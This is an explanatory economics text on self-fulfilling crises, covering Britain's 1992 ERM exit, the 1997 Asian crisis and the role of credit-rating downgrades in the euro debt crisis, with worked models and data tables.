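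Krugman (*Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, 1996) and Danielsson both use a simple equation for the interest-rate mechanism. Let g be the percentage by which the currency is overvalued, and x the devaluation people expect. The government loses (a·g + b·x)² by keeping the peg, where a and b are weights, and a fixed amount C in reputation by abandoning it. If people expect a devaluation, they expect it to correct the overvaluation fully, so x = g.

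Suppose a = b = 1, C = 144 and the currency is overvalued by 8%. If nobody expects a devaluation, the loss from keeping the peg is 64, which is less than C, so the government keeps it. If everybody expects one, the loss is (8 + 8)², or 256, which is more than C, so the government devalues. Either forecast comes true if everybody believes it. With these values of a, b and C, the government keeps the peg regardless of expectations if the overvaluation is below 6%, and abandons it regardless if the overvaluation is above 12%. Between 6% and 12%, the peg is vulnerable because its survival depends on what people expect.

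### Krugman's objection

Krugman accepted that such a range exists but argued that a country whose position is steadily getting worse will not stay in it. Suppose everyone knows the currency in the last example will become more overvalued by one percentage point each year. The government will certainly have abandoned the peg by the time the overvaluation passes 12%. Anyone still holding the currency on that day will take the loss, so traders sell the year before, which makes the peg too expensive to keep in that year. Knowing this, they sell in the year before that, and so on.

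The reasoning stops at the first date when an attack can succeed. At an overvaluation of 6%, with 7% expected the next year, keeping the peg costs (6 + 7)², or 169, so the government abandons it. A year earlier, at 5%, the cost would be (5 + 6)², or 121, and the peg would survive. The attack therefore comes at 6%, on a date anyone who knew the numbers could have predicted. It still causes the devaluation at that moment, but it cannot come at an arbitrary time or be set off by a sunspot.

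According to Krugman, showing that the crisis was self-fulfilling requires showing that a similar attack several months earlier would also have worked. It isn't enough to show that Britain would have stayed in the ERM in September 1992 if traders had not attacked, because that would also be true of a crisis with a predictable date. Obstfeld and the economist Kenneth Rogoff claimed that the attack "would certainly have succeeded had it occurred in August". Krugman replied that they knew this only because Lamont had since turned out to be bluffing.

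Sweden shows why he was cautious. Traders attacked its currency, the krona, in September, and the central bank raised its marginal rate to as much as 500%. At that rate, the trader in the earlier example would have to be about 94% sure of a 10% devaluation within the week. The September attack failed, but another in November succeeded. Someone who had seen only the November attack might have wrongly concluded that it would have worked in September. Krugman thinks that traders may attack once, testing a government's commitment, and then retreat if it holds firm, even if they are just pursuing profits and not trying to learn anything.

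The objection's weak point is its assumption that everyone knows the peg must eventually fail. Krugman himself considers the case where the overvaluation might shrink instead. Let p be the probability that it gets worse in the near future. In the example, an attack can succeed when the overvaluation is above 6%, but it becomes unavoidable only above 6p + 12(1 − p) percent. If p = 1, this threshold is also 6%, so there is no vulnerable range. If p = 0.5, it is 9%, so self-fulfilling attacks are possible between 6% and 9%. Krugman also notes that his argument does not apply to Obstfeld's formal wage model, in which nobody has a reason to look more than one period ahead.

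Britain in September 1992 seems closer to the uncertain case. Its recession could have ended, or German interest rates could have fallen, as they did in 1993. But the government's position was plainly getting harder to sustain, so the vulnerable range may have been narrow.

### Pressure on the pound, day by day

Eichengreen and Naef used records of currency purchases and sales that European central banks had shared with one another in confidence. They collected more than 500,000 daily observations for 1986 to 1995 from the Bank of England's archives. Their index of pressure on each currency rises when the currency falls, when its central bank raises interest rates relative to Germany's, or when the central bank spends reserves to support it. They scaled each component by its usual variation.

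| Date in September 1992 | Britain | Italy | Spain | Portugal | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 11 | 0.9 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Monday 14 | 1.5 | −2.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Tuesday 15 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 0.6 |
| Wednesday 16 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Thursday 17 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Tuesday 22 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 14.2 |

Pressure on the pound was moderate until newspapers published the interview with Schlesinger, then rose to the highest level in the dataset. Eichengreen and Naef consider this consistent with the view that his remark made investors doubt whether central banks would cooperate. Pressure on the Italian and Portuguese currencies also rose sharply on Wednesday, as one would expect if traders thought the remark applied to every weak currency.

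There are two reasons for caution. Most of the 49.7 comes from the Bank of England's own spending, and the index would not include traders who were ready to sell but had not yet done so. Daily figures also can't separate the effect of the interview from that of the morning's rate rise, which some traders may have read as a sign of desperation.

The calm before the attack is not strong evidence for either theory. In Krugman's account an attack comes suddenly, as soon as it can succeed, so the lack of warning that people often cite as a sign of a self-fulfilling crisis fits his account too. Ickes adds that in both theories investors should have seen some risk of devaluation beforehand and demanded extra interest for it.

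Naef tried to estimate what would have happened without the remark. He removed the data on the pound after September 15 and used the pressure on other currencies, the mark's rate against the dollar and German interest rates to predict the pressure on the pound for the next twelve days. The predicted pressure was much lower than the actual pressure, and he concluded that Britain could have stayed in the ERM. But the other currencies were also reacting to the remark and to Britain's exit, so they don't reliably show what would have happened without either. Twelve days is also too short to show whether Britain would have tolerated high interest rates through the winter.

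The French franc also came under heavy pressure the day after Britain left the ERM, shortly before France's referendum on the Maastricht Treaty. Voters approved the treaty on September 20 with 51% of the vote, but the selling continued, and the Bank of France spent $10.9 billion on September 22 alone. The franc stayed in the ERM, and the Bank of France rebuilt its reserves. In a 1997 test on the franc's crisis of 1992–93, the economist Olivier Jeanne found some evidence of self-fulfilling speculation. As in the tests on bank failures, a weakness missing from the data could have produced the same result.

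France kept the franc in the ERM with more help than Britain had. Naef points out that France, unlike Britain, was essential to the ERM, that the franc received active support, and that the Bundesbank made no comparable remark about it. Denmark also stayed in with outside help. When the krone hit the bottom of its band in February 1993, the Dutch central bank bought $2.4 billion worth. Sweden and Norway, which pegged their currencies without being members, had received no such support and had already abandoned their pegs.

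These cases suggest that Schlesinger's remark was more than a sunspot. The Bundesbank was one of the few institutions that could have rescued the pound, and its president had just implied that the pound's rate was wrong. That was information about how much help Britain could expect. Traders already had some of it, since the Bundesbank had agreed the previous Saturday to stop supporting the lira. But the interview was public, so each trader could assume that the others had read it too.

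The remark very probably determined the day of the attack. It may also have caused the devaluation, since the franc recovered from a similar attack the following week. But the pound might have been devalued without it, because the British government was less willing than the Swedish or French to endure high interest rates, and the approaching French referendum could have started an attack within days. Even France kept its membership on the original terms only until the following summer. The Bundesbank spent about DM47 billion supporting the franc on July 29 and 30, 1993, and on August 2 the members widened their bands to 15% either way. If Britain had held on until then, it could have let the pound fall a long way, to about DM2.51, without leaving.

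### What one large trader adds

Soros's $10 billion bet against the pound was less than half what the Bank of England spent on Black Wednesday, so he did not overwhelm the Bank alone. His selling could still have mattered if it changed what other traders did.

In the two-trader game with reserves of 10, suppose one trader moves first and the other can see the move. If the first sells, the second gains 1.5 by selling as well and nothing by holding, so the second sells. The first trader can work this out in advance, and so sells. The equilibrium in which neither sells has disappeared, although the traders have no more money than before and have learned nothing new about the central bank.

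*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2001) models a market with one large trader and many small ones. It builds on a 1998 model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which slight differences in traders' private information leave only one equilibrium. The strength of the peg is the share of all speculative money that traders must commit to break it. If an attack costs each trader 30% of what a successful one pays, and all the traders are small, the peg breaks only when its strength is below 0.7, because above that level each trader is too worried that the others won't join in. At the same cost, a single trader who controlled all the money and knew the peg's strength accurately would attack at any strength up to 1.

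Even when the large trader controls only part of the money and everyone moves at once, his presence leads small traders to attack pegs they would otherwise have left alone. The effect can be tiny, depending on how well informed each side is. It becomes much stronger when the large trader sells first and the others see his position before deciding. Regulators have often called for large funds to disclose their positions to prevent crises, but disclosure could strengthen this effect.

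Krugman suggested that a famous speculator could profit by creating a sunspot. The speculator bets against a currency and then lets people know that he is selling it. As with Diamond's false newspaper story, other traders will sell if they expect enough others to sell. Krugman concluded that governments which blame speculators may have a point, and that it could make sense to discourage or even prosecute people who start unnecessary crises this way. But he also saw that if everyone knew a speculator could break a peg, they would sell before he did and leave him little profit.

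Soros probably did not lead most traders to sell the pound in 1992, because he described his trade publicly only after the currency had fallen. Banks that handled his orders may have guessed what he was doing and sold too, but Schlesinger's remark reached many more people. Chamley argues that a central bank may be able to defend a peg by trading unobserved, because traders who cannot see how much others are selling find it harder to coordinate an attack.

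## The dispute over the Asian crisis of 1997

On July 2, 1997, Thailand stopped defending its currency, the baht, which it had held at about 25 to the dollar since 1990. Within six months, Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea had signed emergency loan agreements with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. Foreign lenders had been lending to all three countries until shortly before the crisis, and hardly anyone had publicly forecast a collapse. Economists have argued ever since about whether those lenders panicked or reacted late to real losses.

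### From the baht to the won

Property prices in Bangkok fell in early 1997, and on February 5 the developer Somprasong Land missed a payment on its foreign debt. Traders attacked the baht in late 1996 and twice more in the following months. Radelet and Sachs (1998), in *The East Asian Financial Crisis*, cite reports that Thailand spent $16 billion defending the peg and by June had promised to deliver another $23 billion.

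After Thailand let the baht float, foreign creditors withdrew money from the whole region. By early September the currencies of Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had each fallen by at least 20%. Each fall made dollar debts more expensive to repay, so companies hurried to buy dollars, which pushed their currencies down further. Korea used up much of its reserves defending the won in October and November. Indonesia's rupiah fell furthest, losing 81% of its value between June 1997 and January 1998, according to the Civil Service College's *The Asian Financial Crisis In Hindsight*.

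Private investors and lenders put a net $93 billion into these five countries in 1996, then took out an estimated $12 billion in 1997. The swing of $105 billion equaled about 11% of the countries' combined GDP. Commercial banks accounted for $77 billion of it, while direct investment in businesses stayed at about $7 billion a year.

The table uses Radelet and Sachs's figures to compare the countries' short-term debts to foreign banks with their central banks' reserves. The last two columns come from *What caused the Asian currency and financial crisis?* (1999) by Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini, who put more of the blame on the countries' own weaknesses. A country's current-account deficit is roughly the amount by which its spending exceeds its income, and it has to cover that gap with money from abroad.

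| Country | Short-term bank debt, mid-1997 | Reserves, mid-1997 | Debt per dollar of reserves | Bad loans, share of lending, 1996 | Current-account deficit, share of GDP, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | $70.2 billion | $34.1 billion | $2.10 | 8% | 4.8% |
| Indonesia | $34.7 billion | $20.3 billion | $1.70 | 13% | 3.3% |
| Thailand | $45.6 billion | $31.4 billion | $1.50 | 13% | 8.5% |
| Philippines | $8.3 billion | $9.8 billion | $0.80 | 14% | 4.7% |
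| Malaysia | $16.3 billion | $26.6 billion | $0.60 | 10% | 3.7% |

### A solvent borrower that nobody will lend to

Radelet and Sachs think the crisis was mainly a panic. They apply Diamond and Dybvig's reasoning to international loans. Suppose a company owes $100 million, of which $60 million is due this year, and its new factory will bring in $150 million next year. If lenders replace the $60 million at 10% interest, the company will owe $110 million next year and can easily pay. But no bank may lend more than $5 million to a single borrower, so the company needs 12 banks. A bank that lends alone will lose its money, because the company will default anyway. The company's creditors will then all demand repayment at once, and the unfinished factory will sell for only $70 million.

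There are two equilibria, one in which all 12 banks lend and one in which none do. In the second, each bank can cite the default as proof that it was right to refuse, like the prophet in Merton's parable. In 1998, Roberto Chang and Andrés Velasco published formal models that treat a whole country as a bank whose short-term foreign debts exceed the foreign currency it can raise quickly.

A country that owes dollars is harder to protect than a bank. Its central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency to stop a domestic run, but it can't create dollars. A bankruptcy court also can't easily hold off creditors in several countries while the borrower reorganizes.

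Radelet and Sachs saw Mexico as a precedent. In early 1995 it had about $6 billion of reserves and owed $28 billion on dollar-linked bonds due within months. The debt was only about 10% of its GDP, yet nobody would renew it. After the United States and the IMF lent Mexico the money, it had a deep recession, then recovered strongly in 1996 and repaid the loan early.

### Guarantees and bad loans

Corsetti and colleagues accept that investors panicked once the crisis had begun, but argue that real weaknesses set it off. Asian governments had a long record of supporting favored banks and companies, so lenders expected them to do so again. This encouraged risky borrowing, as deposit insurance does. Foreign banks lent freely to Thai and Korean banks, apparently counting on a rescue by the government or the IMF.

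Much of this money went into poor investments. In 1996, 20 of Korea's 30 largest conglomerates earned less on their capital than it cost them. Corsetti and colleagues considered seven of the 30 effectively bankrupt in 1997, before the currency collapsed. In Thailand, lightly regulated finance companies borrowed abroad to lend to property developers.

Most government budgets were in surplus or close to balance, but they did not show the danger because they left out the cost of rescuing banks. In early 1998 Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, put that cost at 15% of GDP for several Asian countries, and a year later unofficial estimates had risen to 20–30%. These figures overstate how bad the loans were before the crisis, because the crisis caused some of the losses. A company that could have repaid its loan in 1996 might have been ruined by 1998.

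A companion paper, *Paper Tigers?* (Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini, 1998), explains how such a hidden bill could bring down a currency. In its account, the government has to take over the foreign debts of failed borrowers and may print money to help pay for them. Investors who foresee the inflation sell the currency before the government has printed anything. Their expectations bring the collapse forward, but the currency would have fallen even if nobody had forecast it, because the government would still have had to cover the debts.

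### Evidence that fits both explanations

If the crisis was a panic, it should have struck countries with large short-term debts relative to their reserves, even if their total debts were modest. It should also have eased once creditors stopped withdrawing their money. If bad loans and deficits caused it, countries with those problems should have fared worst, and stopping the withdrawals should not have repaired the damage.

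To test the first prediction, Radelet and Sachs examined 22 emerging economies between 1994 and 1997, including nine that suffered a sudden reversal of capital flows. Short-term debt averaged 1.82 times reserves in the crisis cases and 0.99 times in the others. Total foreign debt hardly differed, at 2.31 and 2.17 times reserves, and corruption did not predict crises either. They concluded that these were crises of liquidity rather than solvency. But five of the nine cases were the Asian countries in 1997, which had a good deal in common and may amount to something closer to one case than five. (Russia, one of only three countries with a high ratio and no crisis, defaulted in August 1998.)

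When Radelet and Sachs presented their paper, the economist Christopher Sims raised a more basic objection, that worried lenders may offer a country shorter loans instead of charging more interest, so heavy short-term debt can be a symptom of weak fundamentals. Corsetti and colleagues' account offers another reason for such debt, since foreign banks could lend carelessly if they expected a rescue. The ratio in the table therefore shows which countries were vulnerable to a run, but not why.

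Interest rates are just as ambiguous. The extra interest that emerging economies paid on their debts fell between mid-1995 and mid-1997, which Radelet and Sachs took as a sign that lenders saw no crisis coming. But lenders who expected a rescue would not have asked for extra interest either. Share purchases are better evidence against the rescue theory, because nobody had guaranteed share prices. Foreigners put $12.1 billion into Asian shares in 1996 and took out $11.6 billion in 1997.

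Bad loans alone also do not explain which countries collapsed. Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, where bad loans were only 3–4% of lending, avoided the worst, as Corsetti and colleagues would expect. But the Philippines had a higher share of bad loans than Korea and a milder crisis. China's currency did not fall, although its share was 14%. China had little short-term foreign debt and ran a current-account surplus. Bad loans seem to have been much more dangerous in countries that also depended on foreign creditors to renew their loans every few months.

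The economist Paul Krugman took both positions within about a year. In *What happened to Asia* (January 1998), he blamed poorly regulated lenders that expected a rescue and drove up asset prices. The economists Corbett, Irwin and Vines contrast this kind of crisis, which starts in the financial system, with Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992.

By 1999, in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, Krugman had moved toward the panic explanation, arguing that a loss of confidence can justify itself when companies owe foreign currency. For example, a Thai company with assets worth 2 billion baht and debts of $50 million owes 1.25 billion baht at 25 baht to the dollar, and is solvent. At 47 baht, roughly the rate at the end of 1997, it owes 2.35 billion and is bankrupt, although its business has not changed. Lenders who left because they expected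 such bankruptcies would have helped to cause them by pushing down the baht. In this account, whether a company is illiquid or insolvent depends on the exchange rate, and therefore on what lenders do.

The two camps partly agreed. In March 1998, Corsetti and colleagues wrote in a summary of their argument that the two views were "not incompatible", and Radelet and Sachs agreed that Asian banks were badly supervised and that Thailand should have acted sooner. Thailand would probably have had to devalue even without a panic, since it had a very large deficit and had already committed most of its reserves. The evidence that panic caused the crisis is stronger for Indonesia, where property prices had not boomed and share prices kept rising until the baht fell.

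### The rollover of Korea's bank debt

In early December 1997 the IMF announced a $57 billion package for Korea. Most of the money would arrive only over three years, and some was a reserve that other governments might never pay out. The IMF's plan assumed that foreign banks would voluntarily renew most of their short-term loans, but many demanded repayment instead. Every day, Korean banks told the central bank how many dollars their foreign creditors wanted back, and it supplied the dollars from the IMF's loan. By December 24 Korea was close to default.

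That day the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve began pressing foreign banks to jointly renew their loans. On January 16 the banks agreed to renew all the short-term debts due in the first quarter of 1998, and on January 28 they agreed to exchange $24 billion of them for claims lasting one to three years. The won stopped falling, and so did share prices in all three countries.

This is the closest thing to a test that the crisis offers. The agreement let each bank expect the others to stay, without making any Korean conglomerate more profitable. It worked much like a suspension of withdrawals in the Diamond–Dybvig model, and the panic explanation predicts the improvement that followed.

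Other changes in the same weeks make the result harder to interpret. The IMF sped up its payments to Korea on December 24. Koreans had just elected Kim Dae-jung president, which removed some doubt about whether the government would carry out the IMF's program. A freeze on repayments also reduces the demand for dollars, so the won would have steadied for a while even if Korea had been insolvent. The Korean government also guaranteed the new claims, so banks may have accepted them because they trusted Korean taxpayers rather than Korean borrowers.

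Events elsewhere in the region give the panic explanation some further support. The baht stopped falling around January 21, when Thailand formally guaranteed all its banks' debts. The rupiah's steep decline ended soon after January 27, when Indonesia guaranteed its banks' debts and in effect suspended payments on short-term foreign debt. In November Indonesia had followed IMF advice and closed 16 insolvent banks to restore confidence, but it protected only deposits of up to about $5,000. Depositors responded by running on the other private banks.

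The Korean agreement is therefore good evidence that creditors were running by December, but much weaker evidence of why they began to leave. Korea's economy shrank in 1998 and grew strongly in 1999, as Mexico's had after its rescue. A panic would explain such a fast recovery, but a cheap currency and repaired banks could also have produced much of it.

### Who forecast the crisis

The Korean economist Yung Chul Park warned in 1996 that East Asia could suffer a crisis like Mexico's, but few people paid attention. Investment banks reported slowing exports and rising property prices without predicting a collapse. On October 1, 1997, three months after the baht floated, a Chase Manhattan newsletter still expected Asian economies to grow by about 6.5% the following year. *The Asian Crisis*, by IMF staff, later stated that "no one could have foreseen" such a sudden and severe crisis, which is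 too strong given Park's warning.

If creditors panicked, they had no prominent forecast to follow. The floating of the baht could have been the public signal instead, since it gave every creditor a reason to check which other countries owed more than they could quickly repay.

Rating agencies, which grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, reacted late. Their ratings of the five countries' government bonds were stable or improving from 1995 until the crisis began. The agencies then cut the ratings sharply, and on December 22 Moody's reduced Korea, Thailand and Indonesia to "junk", the grades considered unsafe for cautious investors. Such a cut can do harm even if it persuades nobody, because some lenders' rules bar them from buying low-rated debt. The economist Robert Hall asked why no private lender had stepped in to profit if these countries were merely short of cash. Sachs answered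 that the sums were too large for any one institution, and that the downgrades had made it almost impossible for lenders with strict investment rules to buy the debt.

Giovanni Ferri, Li-Gang Liu and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1999 that the agencies, having missed the crisis, overreacted. They estimated that the downgrades went further than the countries' fundamentals justified, and concluded that this had raised borrowing costs and driven lenders away. Nada Mora replied in 2006 that ratings had been too high before the crisis and had roughly matched the fundamentals during it. On her account, the agencies were slow to change their ratings rather than too harsh. Whichever estimate is better, the December downgrades came after most of the withdrawals, so they could have deepened the crisis but not started it. (The dispute returned with the euro crisis.)

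Some official forecasts were deliberately too optimistic. The IMF's August 1997 program for Thailand assumed growth of about 3% in 1998. According to the economist Richard Cooper, Thai officials did not want to admit publicly that they expected less, and at least some IMF analysts knew the figure was wrong. The IMF used it anyway to set the government's budget target. By April 1998 the IMF expected Thailand's economy to shrink by about 3%.

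A mistaken public judgment damaged Indonesia's markets in January 1998. On January 6, the government announced a budget that raised spending by 32%. The US Treasury and the IMF immediately denounced it as a breach of the loan agreement. The agreement was confidential, so investors could not check the claim, and the rupiah and Indonesian shares plunged. The whole increase came from the rupiah's earlier fall, and planned spending fell after adjusting for inflation. Within a few weeks, the IMF approved a budget that raised spending by 46%.

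## Government debt and credit ratings in the euro crisis

Between 2010 and 2012, investors demanded steeply rising interest from the governments of Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy. The first three could no longer borrow in the bond market and needed emergency loans from other European governments and the IMF. European politicians called the rating agencies' downgrades a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Insurance Journal's *Head of S&P Germany Rejects Euro Zone Criticism* (2011). The crisis eased in the summer of 2012, after the European Central Bank promised to do whatever was needed to preserve the euro.

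These governments had borrowed in euros, which none of them could create, so they were exposed to a run by their lenders, as the Asian countries that owed dollars had been.

### One government, two interest rates

Calvo (1988), in *Servicing the Public Debt*, showed that a government's debt can have more than one equilibrium, because lenders who fear a default charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

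Suppose a government borrows 100 for a year. The riskless interest rate is zero, so lenders are satisfied if they get 100 back on average. Next year the government will collect 105 in revenue with probability 0.3, or 150 with probability 0.7. If it owes more than it collects, it defaults and pays nothing. Lenders who trust it ask for only 100, which it can pay even if it collects 105. Lenders who doubt it expect to get nothing in that case, so they ask for 100/0.7, or about 143. The government then defaults if it collects 105, as they expected.

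| | Lenders trust the government | Lenders doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | 100 | 143 |
| If revenue is 105 | Repays | Defaults |
| If revenue is 150 | Repays | Repays |
| Chance of default | 0% | 30% |
| Average repayment | 100 | 100 |

Neither set of lenders is mistaken, and a forecaster could correctly publish a default probability of either 0% or 30%. The government is vulnerable to lenders' doubts only if it borrows between 73.5 and 105. If it borrowed 60, even doubtful lenders would ask for only 86, which it could always repay, so their doubts would be unfounded. If it borrowed more than 105, lenders would have to ask for more than 150, which it could never pay, so nobody would lend.

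The large gap between the good and bad years also matters. If revenue in the good year were 120 instead of 150, a government owing 143 would default in either year, so lenders could not protect themselves by demanding that much. *Self Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* similarly argues that Calvo's mechanism matters most when a country faces distinct good and bad times, and especially when its economy is stagnating.

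Calvo suggested a ceiling on interest rates as one possible solution. If the government in the example could commit to never paying more than 5%, it would owe at most 105 and would always repay, so lenders would have no reason to doubt it. But if revenue in the bad year were only 95, the government would default in that year even on a debt of 100, and a 5% ceiling would leave it with no lenders.

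The loop works slowly because a higher rate applies only to new borrowing. If a government owes 120% of its GDP and refinances a seventh of that debt each year, a rise of 5 percentage points in its interest rate adds about 0.9% of GDP to its interest bill in the first year, and 6% of GDP a year once it has refinanced everything. A few months of high rates would hurt such a government without ruining it. Lenders may still stop lending early if they expect the high rates to last.

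### When lenders refuse to renew

In Calvo's model the government can still borrow, but at a rate that makes a later default more likely. Cole and Kehoe's *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (2000) deals with lenders who refuse to lend at all. Suppose a government has 60 of debt due this month and only 25 in cash. It repays the debt if lenders buy 60 of new bonds. Otherwise it defaults immediately, and anyone who bought a few of the new bonds loses their money. Each lender therefore has good reason to refuse if the others do.

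Cole and Kehoe call the vulnerable range the "crisis zone". A government inside it has an incentive to reduce its debt until it gets out. Borrowing for longer periods can also make the zone smaller. If only 20 of debt came due this month, for example, the government above could pay from its own cash, and a refusal to lend would not force a default.

Greece, Ireland and Portugal lost access to the bond market, which looked more like Cole and Kehoe's case, while Italy and Spain kept selling bonds at rising rates, which looked more like Calvo's. A self-fulfilling crisis does not have to end in default. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises, Revisited* describes equilibria in which a government responds to a crisis by selling more bonds at low prices or by sharply cutting its borrowing.

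### How a rating can change the chance of default

S&P and Fitch, two of the three largest credit rating agencies, rate borrowers by their relative risk of default on a scale from AAA down to D. Each step is called a notch, and any rating below BBB− is called junk. Rich countries' governments default so rarely that investors have little evidence for judging how accurate these governments' ratings are.

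A downgrade can raise a borrower's interest rate by giving lenders new information. This effect is probably weaker for governments than for companies, because agencies often rate governments without being asked and have to rely on public data. Rules against holding low-rated debt, which had kept some lenders away from Asia, can also force investors to sell after a downgrade.

A rating can also coordinate lenders who learn nothing from it. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, in *Credit ratings as coordination mechanisms* (2006), argue that where several equilibria exist, a rating gives a company and its investors a "focal point", an outcome that each can expect the others to settle on. In their model, the company chooses between a safe project and a risky one. If enough investors follow the rating, the agency can steer the company toward the better choice, so coordination by a rating agency can do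 good as well as harm. They give an important role to the credit watch, a public warning that the agency may soon change a rating, which gives the company time to respond.

Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, compared laboratory markets with and without a rating agency. Ratings strongly affected what investors did. When investors' choices affected the companies' results, ratings worked mainly by changing what investors expected one another to do, rather than what they thought of the companies.

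Ratings can also cause defaults. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011, published in a journal in 2013) models a company that pays more interest when its rating falls. The owners choose when to default, and the rating agency aims only to be accurate. High ratings keep interest low, so the owners keep paying for longer, while low ratings raise interest, so they default sooner. The ratings prove correct in both cases. In the paper's main numerical example, the expected cost of bankruptcy is about 10% of the company's assets with a "tough" agency and close to zero with a "soft" one.

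Manso argues that, since both agencies are accurate, an agency should also care whether the borrower survives. A small fee, paid by the borrower for as long as it stays in business, would give the agency a reason to. He also shows that a small piece of bad news can eliminate the soft equilibrium, so that even an accurate agency has to cut a rating by several notches at once. None of this happens if the borrower's interest rate is fixed forever, because the rating then doesn't affect what the borrower pays. Governments with mostly long-term debt should therefore be less exposed to their ratings than Manso's company.

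The agencies had faced this problem before the euro crisis. Some loan contracts raise a company's interest rate if its rating falls, and in December 2001 S&P explained why it usually left such clauses out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". S&P corrected this statement in 2004. Moody's acknowledged in 2002 that its ratings could become self-fulfilling forecasts, according to *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating*.

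Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2016), in *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises*, apply similar reasoning to a government whose lenders are deciding whether to renew their loans. Each lender has some private information, and a rating agency that wants only to be right publishes a good or a bad rating. When cash is scarce, a lender might renew only if at least 80% sure of being repaid, so those still willing to renew must have encouraging private information. They learn little from a good rating, but a bad one contradicts what they believed and may lead them not to renew.

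When cash is scarce, a bad rating is therefore more likely than a good one to cause the outcome it predicts, so an agency that wants to be right has a reason to give one. Holden and colleagues conclude that such an agency gives more bad ratings in a crisis than an outside observer with the same information would, and makes default more likely. When cash is plentiful, the agency is too generous and makes default less likely. It does this even without bias or outside pressure. But its ratings have no effect if its information is much less precise than the lenders' own.

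### Greece in 2010 and nine countries in 2012

On April 27, 2010, S&P cut Greece's rating by three notches, from BBB+ to BB+, making Greece the first euro country with a junk rating. S&P estimated that lenders would recover 30–50% of their money if Greece defaulted. Greek bond prices fell sharply. On May 6, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, complained in a joint letter that the agency had acted before anyone knew how large Greece's rescue would be. Holden and colleagues quote the letter's call to consider the agencies' role in "propagating crises".

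The Greek crisis began before S&P's downgrade. Greece had admitted in October 2009 that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, and it had asked for emergency loans four days before S&P acted. In March 2012 private lenders gave up 53.5% of the face value of their Greek bonds, and the 46.5% they kept was within the range S&P had estimated. The downgrade may have worsened the panic that spring, but Greece would probably have defaulted without it.

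An S&P mistake the following year gives better evidence of what a rating can do by itself. On November 10, 2011, S&P accidentally sent some subscribers a message announcing it had downgraded France. The agency took nearly two hours to correct the error, and French government bonds had their worst day since before the euro's launch in 1999. The message contained no analysis, so investors could not have been reacting to new facts about France, though they may have assumed that S&P had some. But Italy's ten-year interest rate had passed 7% the day before, so French bonds might well have fallen anyway.

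On January 13, 2012, S&P downgraded nine of the 17 euro countries. France and Austria lost their AAA ratings, and Italy, Spain, Portugal and Cyprus each fell by two notches. (S&P's European team downgraded euro countries 36 times after 2007, according to Fox Business' *Meet the Man Behind Europe's Debt Downgrades*.)

Downgrades do not always drive up interest rates. After this one, Italy's ten-year rate fell from more than 6% to about 5% by early March, and at the end of the year France's was about one percentage point lower than on the day of the downgrade. S&P had put nearly every euro country on credit watch in December, so lenders had time to react. The ECB had also lent banks €489 billion for three years in December, and it lent another €530 billion in February. Banks used some of this money to buy government bonds. A downgrade seems to have little effect when everyone expects it and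 lenders have plenty of cash.

Torsten Hinrichs, the head of S&P in Germany, defended the agency in July 2011 by arguing that markets would be "even more unsettled" if it kept silent. He had a point, since lenders who know that an agency withholds bad news in a crisis may take its silence as bad news.

### Downgrades the figures did not explain

Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs?*, tested whether the rating agencies had been too harsh. They put Fitch's year-end ratings of 26 developed countries from 1999 to 2010 on a scale from 1 to 21 and estimated how the ratings depended on growth, income per person, the government's budget and debt, inflation, earlier interest rates and euro membership.

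Gärtner and colleagues found that in 2009 and 2010 Fitch rated Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain 2.3 notches lower than their economic figures predicted, on top of a general fall of one notch across all 26 countries studied. The gap shrank to 1.3 notches when they allowed for lasting differences between countries. They estimated that each notch of downgrade explained by the figures added about 0.4 percentage points to the spread, the extra interest a government paid compared with Germany, while each notch of the unexplained crisis downgrade added about 1.35 points. At that rate, 2.3 notches would add about 3.1 points.

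Gärtner and Griesbach extended the comparison to 2011 in a later paper. The University of St.Gallen's *Rating agencies and the debt crisis* gives its results for three countries.

| Country | Downgrade the figures justified, in notches | Actual downgrade, in notches |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.14 | 12 |
| Portugal | 0.5 | 8 |
| Ireland | 1.5 | 7 |

The Greek result is hard to believe. The equation justifies a cut of only a seventh of a notch for a government about to impose one of the largest losses ever on its lenders, so it probably leaves something out. Agencies are supposed to look ahead, and they may have foreseen costs that were not yet in the annual figures. Gärtner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn that their result depends on whether their equation describes what the agency really does. The 2.3-notch estimate also rests on only eight observations, from four countries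 over two years. But Greece's default does not prove the agencies right, because a self-fulfilling downgrade would also have ended in default.

It is also unclear whether the unexplained downgrades caused the higher spreads. Bad news that the equation omits would have led the agency to cut its rating and lenders to raise their rates, even if no lender read the rating. Gärtner and colleagues used weekly data to check which moved first. They could not reject the hypothesis that ratings drove spreads in any of the four countries, and they rejected the hypothesis that spreads drove ratings in two. This is weak support, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. Url's *Rating Agencies* (2012) examined the ratings of four countries on Europe's periphery from 1994 to 2011 and found no evidence of a vicious circle of rising interest rates and downgrades.

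### Spreads that debt did not explain

De Grauwe and Ji (2012), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises in the Eurozone*, looked for signs of panic in government bond spreads. They compared euro countries with "stand-alone" countries, which borrow in their own currencies and so are less exposed to a run. At the end of 2011, Britain owed more relative to its GDP than Spain did, but paid about 2% to borrow for ten years while Spain paid about 5%.

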